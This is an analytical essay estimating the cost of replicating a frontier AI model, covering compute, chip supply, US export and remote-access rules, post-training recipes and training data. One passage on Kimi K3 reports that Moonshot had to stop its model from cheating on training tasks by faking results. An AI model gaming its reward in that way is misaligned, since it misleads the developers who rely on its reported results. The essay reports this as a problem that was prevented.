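Some cases fit this pattern. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4×10^24 operations, compared with 4×10^25 for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative.

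If followers could generally skip exploration, final runs should make up a larger share of their R&D spending than of OpenAI's. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it accused DeepSeek or Moonshot of extracting. This fits too, since it would have been a cheap way to learn from a frontier model. But Z.ai's share is barely higher than OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which is fair given that it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide margins of error.

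The argument is easier to assess with the follower's cost written out:

cost of copying = final run + s × the leader's exploration

Here s is the fraction of the exploration that the follower has to repeat. If the leader split its spending as OpenAI did, the exploration behind the running example cost $7.5 billion.

| Fraction repeated (s) | Cost of copying | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.8 billion | A follower that knows everything in advance |
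| 0.36 | $3.5 billion | MiniMax's division of spending |
| 0.76 | $6.5 billion | Z.ai's division of spending |
| 1 | $8.3 billion | OpenAI's division of spending |

Neither follower came close to the first row. Epoch AI also concludes from their accounts that what followers learn from leaders doesn't eliminate the cost of experiments. A leader's publications seldom list the ideas that failed, so a follower has to test many of them again. A method that worked on one company's chips and data needs new tests on another's. A follower with fewer chips often also has to find a version of the method that needs less compute, which itself takes research.

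Still, followers may have spent more on experiments than copying required. MiniMax and Z.ai are commercial companies that want to overtake their rivals, so part of their exploration went on original ideas and future products. An actor reproducing one known model could skip that work. The absolute sums also favor the followers much more than the percentages do. MiniMax's exploration cost about $109 million, a fortieth of OpenAI's $4.5 billion. MiniMax's models are less capable, so a follower can't necessarily match the frontier at that price, but it can build a useful model some way behind without repeating OpenAI's whole research programme.

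For the running example, $800 million is best treated as a minimum that no developer in this small sample has approached. A follower that resembles MiniMax or Z.ai would need $3.5 billion to $6.5 billion. The cost would be closer to the minimum if the original model's developer had published its methods, and higher if it had disclosed little about them.

The difference matters most to organizations with budgets near the lower figure. If, as in the earlier example, costs fall threefold a year, an organization with $800 million could start immediately if it needed no exploratory work, but would have to wait about 1.9 years if it needed $6.5 billion.

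Knowing how to build a model doesn't remove the delay from training it either. Epoch AI notes that a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leaders moved further ahead. This delay hurts a company chasing the frontier much more than an actor trying to reach a fixed level of capability.

### Why the largest totals are not replication costs

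The sums reported in the news are much larger than any of these. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.8 billion over the first nine months, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent $433 million in all of 2023.

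OpenAI's figure is larger still. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to tens of billions of dollars. He forecast $50 billion for the year, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). That is roughly triple the 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The actual total may differ, since The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company's spending accelerated sharply in the second half.

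Taking $50 billion as the price of matching OpenAI would overstate the cost of the running example's programme by a factor of 6 to 14. Much of the difference is the cost of serving customers, which depends on how many people use a model and how much they use it, not on how the developer obtained the weights. An actor that wants the model for its own purposes pays only for its own use.

How far serving inflates a total varies from company to company, as the breakdown by Epoch AI shows:

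| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving | Serving as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The row for Anthropic is speculative because it relies on press reports of the company's finances near the end of the year. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public provides better evidence. It breaks down a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the share spent on serving customers at less than a third. If the rest all went to research and development, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on R&D compute in six months. At the shares Denain and Wu found, final runs would have accounted for between $570 million and $1.4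 billion of that. An $800 million run is therefore realistic for a frontier developer in 2026.

Even after subtracting the cost of serving, the totals are hard to compare. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the two companies' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that computing and includes it in its costs, whereas OpenAI did not pay for it before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Higher prices also account for part of the recent increase in Anthropic's costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute under short-term commitments costs "significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic bought $5 billion on such terms in the third quarter, about half of the total. Rijo also reports purchase commitments and leases of $895.4 billion, nearly all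 for compute and infrastructure. This sum covers about two decades of research and serving, so it is an even worse measure of what one model costs to replicate.

Serving does affect replication in one way, by bringing in money for research. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was 1.72 times its entire compute bill. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion, roughly equal to that revenue. When the followers listed their shares, their revenue fell well short of their R&D compute costs. MiniMax's covered 37% of those costs in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's covered 15% in the first half. A newcomer with no customers would have to raise the whole $3.5 billion to $6.5 billion from investors or a government.

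## Checking whether money can buy the chips

At $2 per chip-hour, $800 million pays for the running example's final run on paper. The developer still has to find somebody who will supply 400 million chip-hours, and quickly enough that the model isn't out of date by the time training ends. A run of 90 days lasts 2,160 hours, so the invented model needs

400 million ÷ 2,160 ≈ 185,000 chips

working together the whole time. The experiments behind the run need even more capacity. At $2 an hour, the whole development programme of $3.5 billion to $8.3 billion would keep 200,000 to 470,000 chips busy for a year.

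### Who has 185,000 chips

Epoch AI estimates how much hardware five leading American developers use for research, training and serving. It counts in H100-equivalents, converting other chips according to their peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share needed for the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 12% |
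| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 16% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 19% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 30% |

These are rough estimates, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. But even the low end of SpaceXAI's range, 551,000, is three times what the run needs. Fleets this large are recent. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, too few to finish the run in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 a year later, so the run would have used nearly all of them.

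Many chips are outside these five fleets. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers probably used less than half of the total. Companies use much of the rest to recommend posts and advertisements, serve open-weight models or run the workloads of smaller AI companies. The running example needs little more than 1% of the chips in operation, so the difficulty is getting their owners to part with that many at once.

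Epoch AI's comparison doesn't include Chinese labs. The 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and its parent would take at least eleven months to complete the run. Globaia's *Datacenter buildout*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 213,000 Nvidia chips at a single Alibaba site in Zhangbei. These are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with export rules. Each has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so together they equal roughly 32,000 H100s and would take about 17 months.

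Universities are much further from having enough chips. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus-70B with about 6 million chip-hours, and the running example needs 67 times as many. The centre's Alps supercomputer has roughly 10,000 chips comparable to the H100, so it would need four and a half years to train the example if it did nothing else. Public machines of the required size are rare. An Epoch AI study of 500 large AI clusters found that most are privately owned, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*.

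### From a budget to a working cluster

An actor that wants its own cluster has to pay for buildings, cooling and a power supply as well as chips. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, assuming it belongs to a large American cloud company and contains only Nvidia's GB200 servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a higher figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion.

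By Epoch AI's power figures, the 185,000 H100s in the running example would draw about 270 megawatts, roughly as much as 210,000 American homes. About 73,000 of the newer GB200 chips would do the same work with 150 megawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 150 megawatts of capacity would cost nearly $6 billion, though a site that small would probably cost more per megawatt than a larger one. The earlier figure of $50,000 per H100-equivalent puts the cost at $9.3 billion.

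An actor with enough money still has to wait for a working cluster. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in early 2025 to get delivered hardware working, but had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Financing a site, building it and connecting it to enough electricity can take years. An actor that starts without a site therefore gets its model years after one that already has a cluster.

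Renting is faster, and most frontier labs do it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Cloud companies prefer customers who commit early and for a long time, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that AI labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want. Anthropic underestimated demand, and in April 2026 its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because it didn't have enough servers, although it was among the best-funded AI companies in the world.

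Within weeks, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Even at $5 per chip-hour, the $5 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter would buy a billion chip-hours, two and a half times what the running example needs. So a very large block of chips can become available at short notice, at least to a buyer with Anthropic's revenue, and at a high price. But the supplier was a rival developer with spare capacity, and a newcomer can't count on finding another.

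Whether chips or capital are scarcer depends on the company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The Information, introducing a discussion with executives of three cloud companies, calls capital the main bottleneck. Anthropic has investors and tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, while the cloud companies must borrow to build before their customers pay them. A newcomer is worse off than either because it must raise the money before it can join the queue for chips.

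### What American law forbids

For Chinese developers, US export controls are the larger obstacle. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened its export rules on advanced chips in stages since October 2022. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the receiving office is elsewhere.

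In January 2026, BIS relaxed part of its export controls and began reviewing applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include proof of sufficient supply in the United States and independent testing there. The Chinese buyer must also vet everyone who uses the chips, including remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

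Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid most of these rules by renting chips. BIS had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network wasn't an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. American controls therefore didn't stop a data center in, say, Malaysia from renting Nvidia chips to a company that couldn't have imported them (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

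The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows that gap. It requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center to get a license if they know that the data center will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Data centers that already provide such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

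Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives it as 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

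A lab with 758 H100s would need 60 years for the running example, but it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. Under the rule, a lab could therefore train a model of late 2024's standard on rented chips, but not also run the experiments that a developer would want to do alongside the training.

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A Brazilian developer with billions of dollars may therefore need American permission to build its own cluster. It can still rent one abroad, because the limit on remote use covers only customers from Macau and the embargoed countries.

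### What Moonshot stands to lose

Only second-hand reports describe the likely effect on Chinese labs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Cornelißen calculates that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, would then not appear until mid-2027, and also relays a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3.

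 The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how they know this or what they hope to achieve by saying it.

If Moonshot's pace depended on compute alone, a doubled interval would mean that about half of its usable compute is abroad. But compute isn't the only cause of delays. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, and one of the same sources blamed the delay partly on American labs' better defences against distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot may also have used chips it couldn't legally obtain. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that it used export-controlled Nvidia hardware while developing Kimi K3. Even by the sources' account, the rule would slow Moonshot down by months but not shut it out.

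### Ways round a single large cluster

To get enough chips for the running example, a Chinese lab might try to rent just under 750 H100s from each of about 250 data centers. The rule guards against this by adding together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Training one model across 250 sites would probably make them linked. Enforcement depends on the operators noticing the arrangement, which is harder when a customer rents through intermediaries.

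Chinese chips are a more serious alternative. Huawei's 2026 output could be enough for one model, even though Anthropic puts it at only 4% of Nvidia's. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If it makes at least that many in 2026, as recent growth suggests, Huawei's 4% would be over 500,000, nearly three times the running example's cluster. Several labs, cloud companies and government users have to share those chips, and most of the chips will serve existing models, but a government determined to produce one model of this size could concentrate them. Keeping up with a frontier whose compute grows several-fold each year would be much harder, especially as Anthropic reports that China can't yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need.

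The remaining possibility is to train over the internet, using chips in many places with different owners. This makes communication difficult, because chips training one model must repeatedly combine their adjustments to its weights. For a model with 72 billion weights, a full set of 16-bit adjustments takes up 144 gigabytes. The links inside an H800 server can carry that in under half a second, while a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take 19 minutes. Developers work around this by having each site train alone for many steps before the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed.

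The method works at a modest scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on several continents. That took about 6×10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, which its developers presented in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8×10^23 operations. The running example needs a thousand times as many operations as Covenant-72B. Better compression could close part of that gap, but somebody would still have to supply the chips. If every participant contributed a server with eight H100s, the run would need 23,000 participants for 90 days.

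### Who has the money but not the chips

Large Chinese technology companies are the clearest example of buyers that could pay for such a cluster but can't freely buy one. Under American law, they must wait for licenses, share scarce domestic chips or use slower ones. Companies and governments in Russia and Iran face the same restrictions and lack a domestic chip industry of China's size.

A rich newcomer elsewhere, such as a wealthy state without an AI industry, faces mainly a delay. It can rent chips if a cloud company has enough to spare, or build its own data center and wait. Actors that need to hide who they are have a harder time. An order for 185,000 chips attracts attention anywhere, and the new rule requires data centers to check who owns and controls their customers, so a criminal group with $800 million would struggle to spend it on computing power. Universities and most ordinary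 cloud customers rarely face these obstacles because they can't afford nearly that many chips.

All of these obstacles shrink over time for a fixed level of capability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as in the earlier example, the 90-day cluster shrinks from 185,000 chips to about 20,000 after two years. After five years it needs only about 760, roughly the number a Chinese company can still rent abroad without anyone needing a license.

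## Dividing the cost between pre-training and post-training

The estimates so far include the cost of a whole training run. A follower can skip most of that run if somebody has already published a base model, which has gone through pre-training but not post-training. Moonshot published one, Kimi K2, in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model has 32 billion active weights and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3×10^24 operations and would cost nearly $5 million at $2 per chip-hour.

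A follower that downloads an open base model pays only for post-training, which in 2024 was a tiny part of the compute bill. If post-training has since grown to half the bill, an open base model saves a follower much less than it used to, and a developer could publish its base model while keeping its expensive post-training private.

### What developers have reported

DeepSeek-V3's post-training share is at the low end, at only 0.2% of its chip-hours. This is partly because DeepSeek copied V3's reasoning ability from one of its R1 models, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains, and V3's total leaves out the chip-hours used to train that model.

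In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that producing R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model took 147,000 H800-hours, at an assumed cost of $294,000. More than two-thirds of those hours went to R1-Zero, a forerunner trained by reinforcement learning alone. Post-training comes to about 5% of the total when V3's pre-training is included.

Other developers soon spent more. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a full reinforcement learning run that took up to three weeks on 512 H800s, which cost about $530,000 to rent. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost.

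The most detailed figures come from two institutions that publish nearly everything about their models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, spent about nine days post-training its 32-billion-weight model, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the chip-hours used in each stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives timings for a model with 375 billion weights, 23 billion of them active.

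| Model | Figure published | Post-training | What the figure includes | Share of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 5,000 chip-hours | Supervised training and RL, but not the R1 model it learned from | 0.2% |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | Up to 258,000 chip-hours | One full RL run | Unknown |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | "pretraining scale" | RL | About half, if taken literally |
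| DeepSeek-R1 | Sept 2025 | 147,000 chip-hours | RL for R1 and R1-Zero, and making training data | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Over 10% of pre-training cost | All post-training | At least 9% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | May 2026 | 97,000 chip-hours | Preference training and RL, but not supervised training | 8% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Nov 2026 | 13.3 days | 8.6 days of supervised training, 4.7 of RL | Unknown |

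The known shares are all around a tenth or less, except Grok 4's. Grok 4 is also the only model in the table from an American frontier lab, so the share may grow with the budget. But xAI gave no figures, and "pretraining scale" may mean only the same order of magnitude. An even split is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, which imply 57% utilization overall. If half the chip-hours had gone to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, pre-training would have had to run faster than the chips' 16-bit peak.

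Post-training's share of the final runs also understates the compute needed to develop it. Reinforcement learning has less theory to guide developers than pre-training does, so the Olmo team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs made up 91–93% of the chip-hours used for reinforcement learning, against 68.5% for pre-training. Reinforcement learning accounted for about 17% of the whole project's chip-hours, although everything after the shared base accounted for only 8% of the final runs. The institute also used 4.9 million hours on a supercomputer's AMD chips to generate and filter post-training data. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this caused slightly more carbon emissions than all the final runs combined.

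At $2 an hour, the final post-training of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model cost about $193,000. If experiments made up the same 91–93% of the post-training cost, the total was $2.1 million to $2.8 million, about as much as the final run of the base model.

### Why reinforcement learning uses chips so poorly

In pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material. It attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. The model has to generate each attempt one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating.

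The attempts are also long. Olmo 3's reasoning model averaged more than 10,000 tokens per attempt and could use up to 32,768. Generating these attempts took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to that model. The chips that updated the weights sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for more attempts. Because attempts vary in length, a chip that finishes a short one may also have to wait for the rest of its batch. The team gave such chips new work immediately, which Morrison and colleagues estimate prevented a 54% waste. Training models to program adds the cost of starting and running software, according to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026).

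The Olmo figures imply a utilization of roughly 1.4%. The model trained on 18.7 billion tokens of its own attempts, which took about 4.8×10^21 operations at eight per weight per token (two to generate each attempt and six to train on it). The 97,000 chip-hours could have supplied about 70 times as many. Including attempts that the team generated but never trained on would raise the estimate a little. Even so, Olmo 3 supports the lower of Denain and Wu's two ranges, 1–10%, at least for developers without a frontier lab's engineers.

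Many attempts teach the model very little, because common methods compare several attempts at the same task, and the comparison provides no information if all of them succeed or all of them fail. The Olmo team therefore discarded tasks that the model already solved too often. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) presents a method that needed at most a third of the usual batches of attempts in its main experiments, and notes that this brings reinforcement learning within reach of smaller budgets but also makes misuse cheaper.

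### What more reinforcement learning buys

The first large systematic study of the returns is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, writes as:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

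R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, a developer gets half of the possible gain by spending C_mid, 80% by spending four times as much, and 94% by spending sixteen times as much. A follower with a quarter of a leader's reinforcement learning budget could therefore end up fairly close behind, if it started from an equally good base and used equally good methods.

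The curve was regular enough for Khatri and colleagues to predict the final result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the early part of the run. They tested this mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. Tasks that are harder to grade may not follow such a regular curve.

More reinforcement learning compute brings a model closer to its performance ceiling but does not raise that ceiling, while using a larger model can. In the same study, a large mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model after one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A follower choosing among free base models should therefore take the largest one it can run. Publishing a larger base model also makes post-training cheaper for everyone who uses it.

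It is less clear how a developer should divide a fixed budget between the two stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million weights to about 28% for models with 680 million. Shares modestly above or below the best one gave similar results. The trend may not hold for frontier models, which are thousands of times larger. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which pre-training gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls.

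### How Moonshot post-trained Kimi K3

Moonshot's report on its July 2026 model, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives no cost for post-training, but it describes the recipe. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* sets out the steps:

1. **Supervised training.** The model learns from examples of good answers, which gives reinforcement learning a reasonable starting point.
2. **Separate experts.** Moonshot uses reinforcement learning to train nine complete models. Each covers one of three domains (general tasks, work as an agent, and coding) at one of three levels of effort. Every problem has a token budget, and a model that exceeds it gets a reward of −1. Training starts with the largest budget, and Moonshot then shrinks it to produce the models that think less before answering.
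3. **Merging by distillation.** A single student model makes its own attempts at tasks. For each token it writes, the software compares the probability that the student gave that token with the probability given by the expert for that domain and effort level. The student gets a positive reward where the expert's probability is higher and a negative one where it is lower, within fixed limits.

In the last step, if the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the expert gave it 40%, the reward is the natural logarithm of 40/10, or about 1.4. If the probabilities were reversed, the reward would be about −1.4. Every token in an attempt gets its own feedback, whereas a grader may give only one score for the whole attempt.

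Training and evaluation together used 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model can run programs safely. Moonshot also had to stop the model from cheating. For example, the model received no reward for a web development task if it faked the result or the project failed to build.

Other developers use similar recipes. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trained five coding experts separately and merged them by distillation, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). The K2-Horizon team also trained five experts but merged them in a few minutes by combining their weights.

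Splitting the work this way helps followers with limited hardware, because they can train the experts one after another on a modest cluster. Moonshot reports that a reinforcement learning experiment with texts of up to a million tokens fits on a few hundred chips. At $2 per chip per hour, 300 chips cost about $14,000 a day. A follower that wants only a coding model could also train just one of the nine experts.

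The software is becoming easier to obtain too. In *Kimi K3*, his study notes on Moonshot's report, Diogenes counts six engineering projects that the company released under permissive licenses, including the sandbox system. The K2-Horizon team published its reinforcement learning software and checkpoints from every stage of training, so a follower can start from any of them.

### A follower with an open base and one without

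A company that repeated DeepSeek-R1's final training runs from scratch, for example, would pay about $5.6 million to build the V3 base model and $294,000 for R1's post-training, or nearly $5.9 million in all. Downloading the V3 base instead would reduce the cost to $294,000, a twentieth of that total.

For the invented frontier model, the saving depends heavily on how its 5×10^26 operations divide between pre-training and post-training. The table below assumes 35% utilization in pre-training, 10% in reinforcement learning and $2 per chip-hour. It treats all post-training as reinforcement learning and assumes that someone has published an equally good base model.

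| Size of post-training | Starting from nothing | Starting from an open base | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of pre-training's cost | $860 million | $80 million | 91% |
| A fifth of all operations | $1.2 billion | $560 million | 53% |
| Half of all operations | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 22% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 47% of the cost when it uses a fifth of the computation. This result is very sensitive to the assumed 10% utilization. A follower that starts from an open base model would pay $560 million at 10% utilization, $280 million at 20%, and $1.9 billion at 3%.

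These costs cover only the final run. An open base model makes most pre-training experiments unnecessary, but Olmo 3's post-training needed far more experimentation relative to its size than its pre-training did, so starting from an open base removes fewer experiments than one might expect. Training environments and staff cost extra.

The table's main weakness is that nobody appears to have published a base model pre-trained with this much compute. When reinforcement learning uses a fifth of the compute, pre-training uses 4×10^26 operations. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at its release, has 104 billion active weights, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 640 trillion tokens to reach that figure, roughly 40 times as many as it used for K2. K3 can still compete with frontier models, partly because Moonshot gets about 2.5 times as much out of each operation as it did with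 K2.

A free base model may also need more pre-training before it is good enough. When Moonshot upgraded its K2 model to K2.5, it trained the model on about 15 trillion more tokens, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). This roughly doubled K2's pre-training. On the same assumptions, the additional training would cost about $4.6 million, many times more than R1's post-training.

### Whether the frontier's lead lies in post-training

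R1 is good evidence that post-training can matter far more than its cost suggests, since post-training turned an existing base model into a strong reasoning model for 5% of the total compute. Reinforcement learning also improved Olmo 3, raising its scores by 8–13 points on instruction-following tests and 5–6 points on complex reasoning tests compared with the previous training stage.

But a stage can add a lot to a model without explaining the leaders' advantage. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts Moonshot's argument that base models are holding open developers back. The company says open developers have improved post-training quickly, while most of their base models have stayed at around a trillion weights. It expects developers who continue this way to end up with similar models while the best closed ones pull further ahead.

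Moonshot acted on this by building K3 with 2.8 trillion weights. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on an index of nine tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The next-best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. K3 closed two-thirds of the gap between the best open model and the best closed one. But Moonshot also changed its architecture, training data and post-training, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the larger base.

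The tests on which followers still lag are better evidence of which stage is easier to copy. K3 is furthest behind on research-level science questions. A review of Moonshot's report, also titled *Kimi K3*, gives K3's score on the physics test CritPt as 23.4%, against 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. K2-Horizon, which had a much smaller pre-training budget than the invented model, is also weakest on such questions, but it beats GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller OpenAI model, on a test of using software tools. Post-training concentrates on practical skills like tool use, while pre-training supplies most of a model's knowledge, so one would expect roughly this pattern if post-training were easier to copy. However, closed labs may also have given their models more practice on scientific problems, which would produce the same pattern.

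Post-training could account for much of the frontier's lead in hacking, even if it accounts for little of the lead in general knowledge. According to the same review, K3 found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but it failed to produce a working attack in 75% of tests that involved taking control of an operating system's core. It got stuck in unproductive debugging, chose poor strategies and submitted attacks without checking them properly. More reinforcement learning could plausibly correct these habits without a larger base model.

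The division of cost affects what a developer achieves by publishing its base model and withholding the finished version. For the hypothetical model, someone who wanted all of the finished version's abilities would still need $80 million to $1.4 billion of computing for the final post-training run. Few universities or criminal groups could pay even the lower sum. Someone who wanted a single skill would need much less. If post-training consisted of nine equally expensive experts, as in a simplified version of Moonshot's recipe, one expert would cost between $9 million and $160 million. Someone who would accept most of the possible improvement, rather than all of it, could spend even less, because the last part of the gain takes the most compute.

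## Pricing the data, human feedback and training environments

The estimates so far cover computing and assume that the developer already has something to train on. Pre-training needs trillions of words of text and code. Post-training needs example answers, judgements of which answers are better, and practice tasks with graders. A follower can download much of the text for free and buy practice tasks for a few hundred dollars each, but it can't easily buy records of how a leading lab's customers use its models.

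### Web text and code

Developers gather most pre-training text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) notes that this has historically cost them almost nothing. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and many did so once AI companies began collecting text on a large scale. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, websites had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a popular web collection, and more than 28% of its most important, actively maintained sources.

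The file is only a request, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that AI companies routinely ignore it. The restrictions probably hurt open researchers most, because anyone can check what data they used, while closed labs and criminal groups face no such scrutiny. Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) calls the loss of open data a crucial factor that has hampered truly open AI research. Older archives still contain text from before the restrictions, so a newcomer mainly loses recent material.

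Public collections have still grown. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on a public mix of about 6 trillion tokens. In November 2026 the *K2-Horizon* team published its training data and the software that built it. The data include a corpus of 22 trillion tokens that four of the project's models used. About 10 trillion of the project's pre-training tokens are synthetic.

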